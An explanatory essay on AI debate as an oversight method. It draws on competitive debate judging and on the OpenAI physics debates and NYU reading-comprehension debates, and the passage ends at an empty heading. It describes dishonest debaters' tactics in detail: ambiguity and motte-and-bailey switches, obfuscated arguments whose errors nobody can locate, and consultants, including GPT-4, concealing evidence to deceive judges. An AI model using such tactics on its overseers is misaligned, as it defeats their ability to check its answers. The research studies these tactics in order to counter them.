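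University debates sound more like ordinary speech than policy rounds do, but the judging standard may not be the main cause. The teams also have just 15 minutes to prepare and cannot read out a season's worth of research.

In 2014, organisers at the HWS Round Robin, an elite tournament, tested whether expert judges decide as ordinary intelligent people would. Monash Association of Debaters' *Comparing experienced judges and lay judges* describes the study. The tournament had 16 teams, about 16 highly regarded judges and 20 preliminary debates. The researchers added panels of lay judges, drawn from 40 staff and students with no experience of competitive speaking. Each lay judge had about 30 minutes of instruction. All the judges wrote down their own ranking of the four teams in each debate before discussing it with their panel.

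The researchers compared rankings of four teams by counting how many of the six possible pairs were ordered differently. Before discussion, two experts on the same panel disagreed on about two pairs on average, compared with about three expected from random rankings. Lay judges did only slightly worse than the experts, and the difference was not statistically significant. None of the expert panels began in full agreement.

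The lay and expert panels reached fairly similar final decisions. In 44% of comparisons, they gave the same ranking or differed on a single pair, and they never differed on more than four pairs. But these differences added up over the tournament, and two of the four finalists would have been different if the lay judges had decided. The sample was small, and most of the experts probably knew who the debaters were. The judges ranked persuasiveness, so their agreement does not show that they found the truth.

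Discussion changed the experts' rankings by an average of 1.8 pairs and the lay judges' by 1.3. The researchers could not tell whether this improved the decisions. In two-sided formats, a panel's disagreement appears in the vote. The first national championship final, in 1947, ended 3–2, and the National Debate Tournament's published results include more 3–2 and 4–1 decisions from 1949.

In the HWS study, the second opposition team, which speaks last, tended to do better with both groups of judges, and the first government team, which opens the debate, tended to do worse. Both tendencies were stronger among lay judges. The researchers found the same pattern in seven years of results from the tournament and in the 2014 world championships. This is consistent with a last-mover advantage, but opening is also hard in itself, because the first team has to set out a case before hearing any objections.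 Habits peculiar to competitive debaters probably do not explain the pattern, because newcomers to judging reacted in the same way.

Side and speaking order may also matter in American formats. In Public Forum, the winner of a coin toss picks either a side or a place in the speaking order, according to Chandler Unified School District's *Public Forum Debate Judging*. At the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), Hennigan and Brouwer have assembled a dataset covering 12 years of college Lincoln-Douglas debate to test whether either side has an advantage.

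### Judging norms and false claims

Competition judges keep written notes, known as the flow, of each argument and the replies to it. Each of the main norms, including the flow, protects something but also has a drawback.

| Norm | What it protects | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Record every argument on the flow | The judge's memory, and a decision the judge can explain | A long list of weak points may look stronger than one good argument |
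| Treat an unanswered argument as conceded | Debaters who engage with their opponents | False claims that the opponent missed |
| Ignore new arguments in the last speeches | The opponent's chance to reply | Errors that nobody noticed until late in the round |
| Keep the judge's own knowledge out | Debaters whose views the judge dislikes | False claims that the judge recognises |
| Publish judges' preferences | Debaters' ability to prepare | Styles that suit a few judges and confuse everyone else |
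| Use a panel | The result, against one judge's mistake | Mistakes that most judges share |
| Decide as an ordinary intelligent voter | Debaters who speak to a general audience | Falsehoods that sound plausible to a non-expert |

Together, the norms can protect a false claim better than any one of them would alone. Suppose a debater says that no carbon tax has ever reduced emissions. This is false, but the opponent is busy with other arguments and doesn't reply. The judge's flow shows no answer, so a strict judge accepts the claim. The magazine America printed a critic's complaint that unanswered arguments counted as true "no matter how inane". Judges are also instructed not to intervene, on Public Forum ballots for instance, so even a judge who has read the research on carbon taxes should accept the claim. If the opponent notices the error and corrects it in the final rebuttal, the correction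 counts as a new argument and the judge should ignore it.

A panel doesn't help here either, because judges who all follow the same rule about unanswered claims will all accept the same falsehood. If three judges each had a 70% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 78% of the time.

Under the ordinary-voter standard, the HWS researchers told their lay judges to reject claims that an ordinary educated person would reject, even if no other debater had refuted them. Such a judge could dismiss the argument that a Middle East policy would lead to nuclear war with Russia. The judge would probably still accept the claim about carbon taxes, because most educated people don't know the research. AI debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot settle alone, where most of the dangerous errors would be ones that the judge doesn't know enough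 to notice.

Evidence rules deter forged and doctored quotations, but they allow accurate quotations from an author who was wrong. The National Speech & Debate Association requires debaters who cite a specific work to have the source available, and it bans them from cutting words out of the middle of a quotation. Stoa (2025), another American league, lets judges examine the evidence after the round and disregard any that is deficient.

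There is still a good case for restraining judges, because a judge who can overrule the debaters brings in prejudices as well as knowledge. *The "dirty slate"*, a 2005 Texas Tech University thesis on parliamentary debate, found signs of political bias in both tournament results and surveys.

A better rule for oversight would treat an opponent's silence as evidence for a claim, with its strength depending on the circumstances. If a capable opponent had plenty of time to answer a single claim and did not challenge it, the claim is probably hard to refute, but silence means very little when the opponent had 12 seconds for each of 26 claims. This is a reason to limit the number of live arguments in AI debate before adopting any rule about conceding them.

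### What arguing an assigned side does to the debater

Because debaters are assigned their sides, researchers can measure whether they come to believe what they have to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, measured this at four international competitions in the British Parliamentary format, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries, who argued 19 motions.

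The debaters learned their motion and their randomly assigned side, prepared for 15 minutes and then completed a survey before anyone spoke. They completed another after the debate, before hearing the result. The surveys had three measures:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.
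- **Confidence.** They gave the probability that teams on the proposition side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. This excluded their own debate, so it measured faith in the case rather than in themselves.
- **Attitudes.** They divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, choosing from nine possible splits.

Accurate answers to the first two measures improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. Before the tournament, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. The gaps below show how much more proposition debaters favoured the proposition than opposition debaters did.

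| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points (online events only) |
| Attitudes | 0.10 of a step, not statistically significant | 0.20 of a step |

Before the debate, the first two gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average effect across all three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. The shift was modest, but it appeared after only 15 minutes of preparation, in people who knew their side had been assigned at random.

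Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the gap in debaters' beliefs. None of the changes between the two surveys was statistically significant, although debaters had clearly been listening. In the online events, the average number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5. On the second day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debate.

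The more experienced half of debaters had a smaller gap in factual beliefs than the less experienced half, about four percentage points compared with about 10, but the two groups had similar gaps in confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Judges at the online events predicted the effect in advance and slightly overestimated it for factual beliefs, so being aware of the bias was not enough to prevent it.

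This seems to happen partly because debaters look harder for arguments on their own side. After preparing, they could list almost one more argument for their position than against it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of that on confidence. Judges also gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side, but the evidence for this was weak.

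Experiments with human debaters have to allow for this effect. If a debater assigned to a wrong answer says after the round that the answer is probably right, the assignment may have produced some of that confidence.

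## Human experiments: the OpenAI physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran debates at OpenAI in which people played the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics question argued about it before a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team's account, *Writeup*, compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. If the team could not find rules that made human experts answer honestly, training more knowledgeable AI systems to do so would probably be difficult too.

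The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It had first planned a more conventional study, in which debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters and crowd workers would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing, or had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. It dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, were still unreliable. The team decided that honest debaters needed a large, obvious advantage, which would also be quicker to check for than a small statistical difference.

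The team designed the rules iteratively rather than running a controlled trial. They ran debates, looked for a way the dishonest side could win, changed the rules to prevent it and started again. Most of the testing was internal, and Barnes played both sides in at least one debate. *Writeup* gives no success rate for any version of the rules. Barnes told Filan (2021) on the AI safety podcast AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The debates are therefore better evidence of how particular rules fail than of how well the final rules work.

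The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same. It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water. The team needed questions that would confuse attentive judges but not the debaters, who also had to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies caused trouble because nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation, even though videos showed what happened.

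### Why free text failed

In the early free-text debates, the dishonest debater often avoided answering precisely. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density varied within the ice. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges struggled to track which questions still needed an answer, and the debaters often repeated their most persuasive points instead of narrowing the disagreement.

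The notes competition judges keep would solve only part of this problem. They show whether a debater replied, but a judge who doesn't know the physics may not be able to tell whether the reply answered the question. Barnes gave Filan the example of two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. Even a very careful listener wouldn't know which mistake to investigate.

The dishonest debater could also set the framework for the debate by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making statements that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater seemed to do worse when limited to attacking this argument than when presenting their own case.

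### Symmetrical turns and short arguments

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was concerned about a similar imbalance in policy debate, where attacking a case may be easier or harder than building one. The OpenAI team also worried about advantages from speaking first or last. Policy debate tries to balance the sides through the order of speeches, whereas the team gave both debaters the same tasks at the same time.

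Under the revised rules, each round works as follows:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both simultaneously write arguments of two to four supporting claims. Each debater has 250 characters, including the statement they are defending.
3. Both simultaneously write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
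5. One challenged objection, with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of a new round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
6. The debate ends when it reaches a preset depth or when no challenged objections remain. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

Reading 250 characters aloud at a normal pace takes about 20 seconds, far less than a constructive speech. The judge can look at earlier rounds for context but should base the decision on the final one.

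The rules did not specify how to choose among the challenged objections. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose, which made the test harder for the honest debater.

Judges assumed that exactly one debater was completely honest. Clear evidence of a lie therefore decided the debate, and judges could accept anything both sides agreed on. Debaters conceded objections only by choice, whereas a policy debater can concede an argument by running out of time.

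### Counting the primes up to 20

*Writeup* illustrates the rules with a dispute about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says there are nine. The table shows one way to divide the count.

| Round | Dishonest claim | Support for the claim | Honest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | Five up to 10 and four between 10 and 20 | There are eight |
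| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | Three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | None needed, because the judge can check | There is only one |

In the first round, the count between 10 and 20 is correct, so the honest debater objects to the count up to 10. The dishonest debater challenges this objection, which becomes the subject of the second round.

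The false claim in the second round depends on the ambiguity of "between". If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the total counts each number once, but the range contains only one prime. The dishonest debater wants to use whichever meaning the honest debater has not attacked.

The honest debater asks the dishonest debater to define the range before choosing an objection. The dishonest debater defines it as greater than 5 and no more than 10. The honest debater therefore attacks the count of two, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

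### The iceberg that meant two things

In the physics debates, ambiguity was harder to remove. One question involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and the bubble holds ten litres of air below the waterline. Floating ice displaces its own weight in water, so 90 litres of the iceberg are under water, made up of 80 litres of ice and ten of air. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are under water. The ice now displaces 90 litres instead of 80, but the ice and air together already displaced 90 litres, so the water does not spill over.

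The dishonest debater argued that the displacement increases and that an increase makes the water spill. The first claim is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and the second only if it means the whole object. Whichever claim the honest debater challenged, the dishonest debater could say they had used "the iceberg" in the sense that made it true. This trick is known as the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

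An honest debater can explain the switch, but the explanation *Writeup* suggests takes about 220 of the 250 characters, and explanations like this did not work reliably. The judge could not simply rule against whoever made an ambiguous statement, because honest debaters also write ambiguous sentences when they have so little space. Recursion made the problem worse, since each new round dropped some of the context that clarified the meaning.

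### Cross-examining copies

Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need and then use only those claims. This resembles a constructive speech followed by rebuttals that cannot introduce new arguments. But a debater would need to prepare for every objection an opponent might raise, and Barnes concluded that nobody could write that much. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that did not know what had happened later in the debate.

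When an AI debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask that copy a question, with the question and answer each limited to 200 characters. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, to fresh copies that cannot communicate with one another. The judge does not see the questioning, and the opponent then quotes the most useful answer in an argument.

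In the iceberg debate, the question would be whether the displacement includes the air. There are three possible results:

- **The copies usually say it means only the ice.** The honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over.
- **The copies usually say it includes the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
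- **The copies avoid the question.** The honest debater rephrases it and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasive answers.

The copies cannot choose the convenient meaning because they don't know which step is under attack. Answering at random doesn't help either, because any two conflicting answers reveal the contradiction. If each copy is equally likely to give either answer, ten copies have only a one-in-512 chance of all agreeing.

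Competitive cross-examination has some of these benefits, but it comes straight after the speech, when the questioner may not yet know which ambiguity will matter. The person answering also remembers every earlier question and can often guess where the next one is leading. With saved copies, the questioner can wait until it is clear which ambiguity matters and still question a copy that has no information about the later debate.

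### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examining copies also extends the range of questions that debate can settle in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that can be checked in exponential time.

Suppose a short computer program describes a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points, and Alice claims that the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A proof would list the colour of every point, which is far too much to write down. If Bob questions only one copy of Alice, she can invent colours as she goes and keep the few he asks about consistent. But separate copies of Alice cannot coordinate invented answers, so they must all answer from the same fixed colouring or risk contradicting one another. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed colouring gives some pair of linked points the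 same colour, and Bob can ask about that pair.

*Writeup* applies the same reasoning to the halving method for long computations. If each state of the program is too large for the judge to read, Alice can describe it only vaguely. After two rounds, her descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Alice can then interpret the midpoint one way if Bob challenges the first half and another way if he challenges the second.

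Bob can ask the copies for a single bit of the state at any step. Their answers commit Alice to one complete record of the computation, as if she had written it all down, and Bob uses that record to find a wrong step. At the end, the judge reads only the few bits involved in that step. If Alice changes one of them, Bob can show that the copies gave a different answer.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In July 2020, Hubinger noted in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that debate can solve fewer problems if we consider only what a polynomial-time human can verify and don't assume optimal play. Bob must also be able to predict what the copies will say. Running the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee this, because each side may put all its effort into its own case. Barnes told Filan that the two debaters would also share activations, the model's internal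 signals.

### Substitutes for copying a person

The OpenAI team could not save copies of its human debaters, so it devised two substitutes. In the first, debaters told each other in advance how they would answer questions about their statements. If an answer was unexpected, the debate went back to that statement, the speaker committed to a meaning, and the debate continued from there. This required good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back to avoid finishing.

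The second substitute used teams of two, and one member of each team left the room. If a debater suspected that an opponent had changed the meaning of an earlier statement, the opponent's absent partner read the debate up to that statement and answered the same question. The challenger's partner then read the whole debate and both answers and tried to guess which answer came from the opponent's partner, and the challenger's team won the debate if the guess was correct.

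The researchers had not tested the second method when they published *Writeup*, and a reader soon found a flaw. A random guess would succeed half the time, so a team that expected to lose should challenge its opponents even if they had been consistent. By December 2020, the researchers had a simpler version, in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

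*Writeup* says cross-examination seemed to help in practice. But the human debates could test only these substitutes, which rely on cooperation, good notes or guesswork. They did not test the version with separate copies, which the NEXP result depends on.

### Changes to the rules in 2020

The team kept revising the protocol. In August 2020, its post *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to break the "somewhat complicated" rules. It also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least two months. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot and then make the attacks harder, perhaps by offering prizes for dishonest wins.

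One new problem was looping. If the rules sometimes picked the dishonest debater at random to choose the next subject, that debater could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from ending. Barnes and Christiano describe the solution, called recursion payments, in their December 2020 update. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are willing, the protocol picks one at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

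Suppose a debater loses two points for each choice and gains 20 for exposing an error. An honest debater who needs five choices to reach the error loses ten points and finishes ten ahead. A dishonest debater who makes five choices also loses ten points but gains none, because the honest argument contains no error. This scoring relies on the debaters knowing where the mistake is, because the judge doesn't. It stops working if the honest debater doesn't know either.

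The team also changed the judge's task from deciding whether a claim was true to choosing the better of the debaters' competing answers to a question. They did this because a claim's truth can be unclear, as with "the King of France is bald" when France has no king. Each round also included a question about what its answers implied when taken together, so that an honest debater could challenge a misleading framework made of true statements.

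Uncertain answers also needed a different reward. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. A competition ballot, which records only who won, would reward the overconfident forecast, because it would be the better one in 98 cases out of 100. Barnes and Christiano proposed a score that depends on the probability each debater gave to what happened. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points over the honest one in each of the 98 cases, or about two points in total, but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two.

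Judges remained a weakness. The team recruited people online and accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question. This screening produced attentive judges who still found the debates difficult. But Barnes told Filan that the team had mostly assumed judges would follow their instructions, and that a debater might persuade them not to.

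Barnes had seen something similar in policy debate, where a team may argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for it regardless of the facts. Asking for the better answer instead of the true one makes this tactic harder to rule out, because a debater can argue that an answer is better if choosing it would have good consequences. Barnes did not want to ban such arguments altogether, since some questions are about what a person should do.

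### Arguments too large to check

Several problems remained in the 2019 rules. The team was unsure how much a judge should infer from a conceded objection, and suspected that dishonest debaters could cause enough confusion to force a draw. It also thought the cross-examination game might have no equilibrium. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent is another copy of the same model. This could produce strange or unstable behaviour in training.

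The most serious problem was an argument too large or confusing for either side to check. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the honest debater could not show a flaw in it, much as judges in policy debate accept an argument that nobody answers.

One debate asked which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes, playing both sides, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. In the dishonest role, Barnes used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to suggest that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the faulty step. A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but would have had to weigh two whole arguments, which recursion was supposed to make unnecessary.

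By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that for every physics question they had studied, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument, with an error that neither side could locate. Honest arguments could look very similar. They mapped out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 questions with less than half of the tree filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest questions, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

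They had no solution, and they called their earlier hope that debate could verify arguments of almost any size "overly optimistic". They suggested that machine-learning experiments or theory would be better than more human debates for investigating possible remedies.

The evidence for this negative conclusion was also informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had constructed several such arguments and informally judged that a practised debater could produce more, but had not robustly shown this in experiments. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically.

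The later prover-estimator protocol avoids some obfuscated arguments, but it has no counterarguments or cross-examination. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether researchers can restore both without allowing obfuscated arguments again.

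## Human experiments: university debaters arguing over hidden texts

The OpenAI team never reported how often judges picked the right answer in its physics debates. A group at New York University (NYU) later ran debates that it could score against an answer key. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had little or no access to it. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.

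### Short debates in 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported the first experiment in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who each read a story and defended one of two answers to a question about it in up to 500 characters, with one to three short extracts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds to look through the story. They saw the story by itself, with the extracts, or with both the extracts and the arguments.

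Judges were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had found it the most tempting. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when extracts were added, and 71.7% when arguments were added as well.

Many judges may hardly have read the arguments. The median judge took 57 seconds with them and 54 without, although two arguments could add up to 1,000 characters. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or had more extracts. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so judges could not use length to tell which answer was right.

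These arguments included no rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to attack the existing arguments, to test whether rebuttals would help. They also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each decision. Judges could abstain, and the bonuses made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure.

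After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to 13–14%, with or without arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either bonus scheme.

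Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Members of the research team read four of the stories and gave the arguments average marks between 7.1 and 7.9 out of ten. At least 85% of the counter-arguments they checked clearly answered the opposing argument.

### Experienced debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed several parts of this design at once. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge question the debaters and recruited people with competitive debating experience. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the NYU debate team who had competed for at least a year. Six were researchers on the project, three of whom had also competed, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Participants served as both debaters and judges.

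Each debate followed the same steps:

1. The judge read the question and both answers, and gave a probability for each.
2. The debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously, each defending an assigned answer.
3. The judge updated the probabilities, asked questions or made comments, and decided whether to continue.
4. If the judge continued, the debaters replied one after the other, and the judge repeated the third step.

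A statement could contain 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. The average story had 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal at most 1.8% of it. The researchers used only questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but careful readers had all got right. They also dropped any question that one or two sentences from the story might answer. In 91% of debates, the judge started out almost undecided, giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

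In the consultancy baseline, one participant defended a single answer, which was correct half of the time. The judge saw both answers and could ask as many questions as in a debate. Consultants had twice as much space per round as a single debater, 1,500 characters with up to 500 of quotation, so that both formats allowed the same amount of text per round.

### How the task differed from a tournament round

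Like students in a tournament, these debaters argued for whichever side the organisers assigned. But they wrote their statements, so speaking fast didn't help, and the character limit left room for only a few points. They could make new arguments at any stage. A judge who was unsure could ask for a particular passage or tell a debater what they still had to prove.

The scoring also gave debaters different incentives than a ballot would. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally assigned to their answer. Raising this probability from 1% to 2% added one point, as did raising it from 50% to 100%, so a debater who was clearly losing still had a reason to argue well.

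A judge's score was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they extended the debate. Before that deduction, a judge who was 90% confident in an answer scored −0.15 if it was right and −3.32 if it was wrong. The group ranked everyone by their average score in each role.

Tournament judges usually have no answer key, so they cannot learn whether they voted for the right side. The NYU judges saw the correct answer after every debate, and the participants met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, so they practised finding the right answer as well as winning.

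### Accuracy, length and calibration

The group collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters or consultant in some of them, but the judges were always human.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
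| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Characters written per round | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| New quotation per round (characters) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. Because some of the questions were faulty, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect debate would give only about 92.5% accuracy.

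The difference between debate and consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it remained so after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.049). With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. The researchers also added consultancy only in June, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

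Debates took 68% as many rounds as consultancies, but the difference in reading length was smaller because debaters wrote more in each round. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average number of characters per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy.

Calibration error, the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right, was 11 percentage points in debate and 17 in consultancy. Judges were still overconfident in debates, where they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. The scoring rule penalized overconfidence heavily. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average and only slightly worse than the debate average.

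### The same question with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells weapons to two Cuban agents. The right answer was that he wanted to use the agents as scapegoats, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer. The honest debater eventually quoted a later scene, in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice for ammunition in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

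In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same line about disturbances. When the judge asked what evidence the other side might use, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice. After 11 statements, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but judges failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong.

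### Verified quotations and evidence rules

Verified quotations serve the same purpose as the evidence rules of competitive debate. Some leagues let judges inspect a source after the round, but the NYU software highlighted exact quotations and showed their position in the story as soon as a debater used them. Participants could still copy out unverified passages, and the judge in the *Cool War* consultancy eventually refused to accept any more.

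An accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves something out. In another consultancy, the question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have adapted to another planet. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted a phrase about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge asked for the text that followed, and noticed from the position numbers that the consultant had left some of it out. The consultant supplied the missing words only in the eighth statement. They were that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The story also mentions a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by becoming changelings. The judge chose the right answer, efficient labour and shorter sentences, with 90% confidence.

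The National Speech & Debate Association bans cuts like this. Position numbers help a judge catch them, but only a very patient judge would have found this one. An opposing debater with the full story could have pointed it out in the next statement.

This may also be why debaters quoted less per round than consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an equally well-informed opponent cannot refute it, so the debater needs less evidence. An unanswered claim is more likely to be sound here than in a policy debate round, because these debaters had few claims to answer and no time limit on their speeches.

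### When GPT-4 replaced the people

GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. In the *Cool War* debate, both copies of GPT-4 kept using the same line about disturbances. Judges also rated how well debaters answered each other on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and humans 2.5.

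GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. These figures are for a 2023 model. Later models debated better, both with careful prompting in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and after training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

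### Whether debating skill made the difference

Michael and colleagues see a trend in which judges are more accurate with skilled debaters in debate but less accurate with them in consultancy. Accuracy was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with the more skilled human debaters in debate, compared with 80% and 74% in consultancy. If this pattern held for stronger AI systems, an opposing debater would become more valuable as the systems became more persuasive. But neither difference was statistically significant. People and GPT-4 also differed in much more than debating skill, including how well they chose quotations and how willing they were to deceive.

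The consultancy results suggest that a consultant's skill alone does not help a judge, since skilled human consultants were much better than GPT-4 at defending wrong answers. Measuring what debating experience adds would require a comparison group of equally careful readers who had never competed, but the researchers had only a few participants without competitive experience and did not report their results separately.

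The experiment can isolate only one cause with any confidence, the presence of an informed opponent.

| Possible cause of success | Does comparing debate with consultancy isolate it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An informed opponent | Yes, apart from the changes in participants over time | Dishonest consultants often concealed the key evidence |
| Skill in debate | No, because experienced debaters took part in both formats | Accuracy in debates was higher with people than with GPT-4, but not significantly |
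| Careful reading | No, because debaters and consultants all had the story | Honest debaters lost some debates by missing evidence |
| Verified quotations | No, because both formats used them | Extracts seemed to help judges in the 2022 one-turn study |
| Longer exchanges | No, because judges chose when to stop | Some judges went wrong by stopping after one round |
| Questions from the judge | No, because both formats allowed them | Pilot debates without questions were more confusing and often ended too early |

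Comparing these results with the 2022 experiments doesn't separate these causes either, because the earlier judges could search the story themselves, could not ask questions and saw at most one reply. The two sets of experiments also had different baselines, so debate could fail in the first and succeed in the second without contradiction. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments improve on what judges can work out alone from the story and extracts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one who may be lying.

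### The errors that remained

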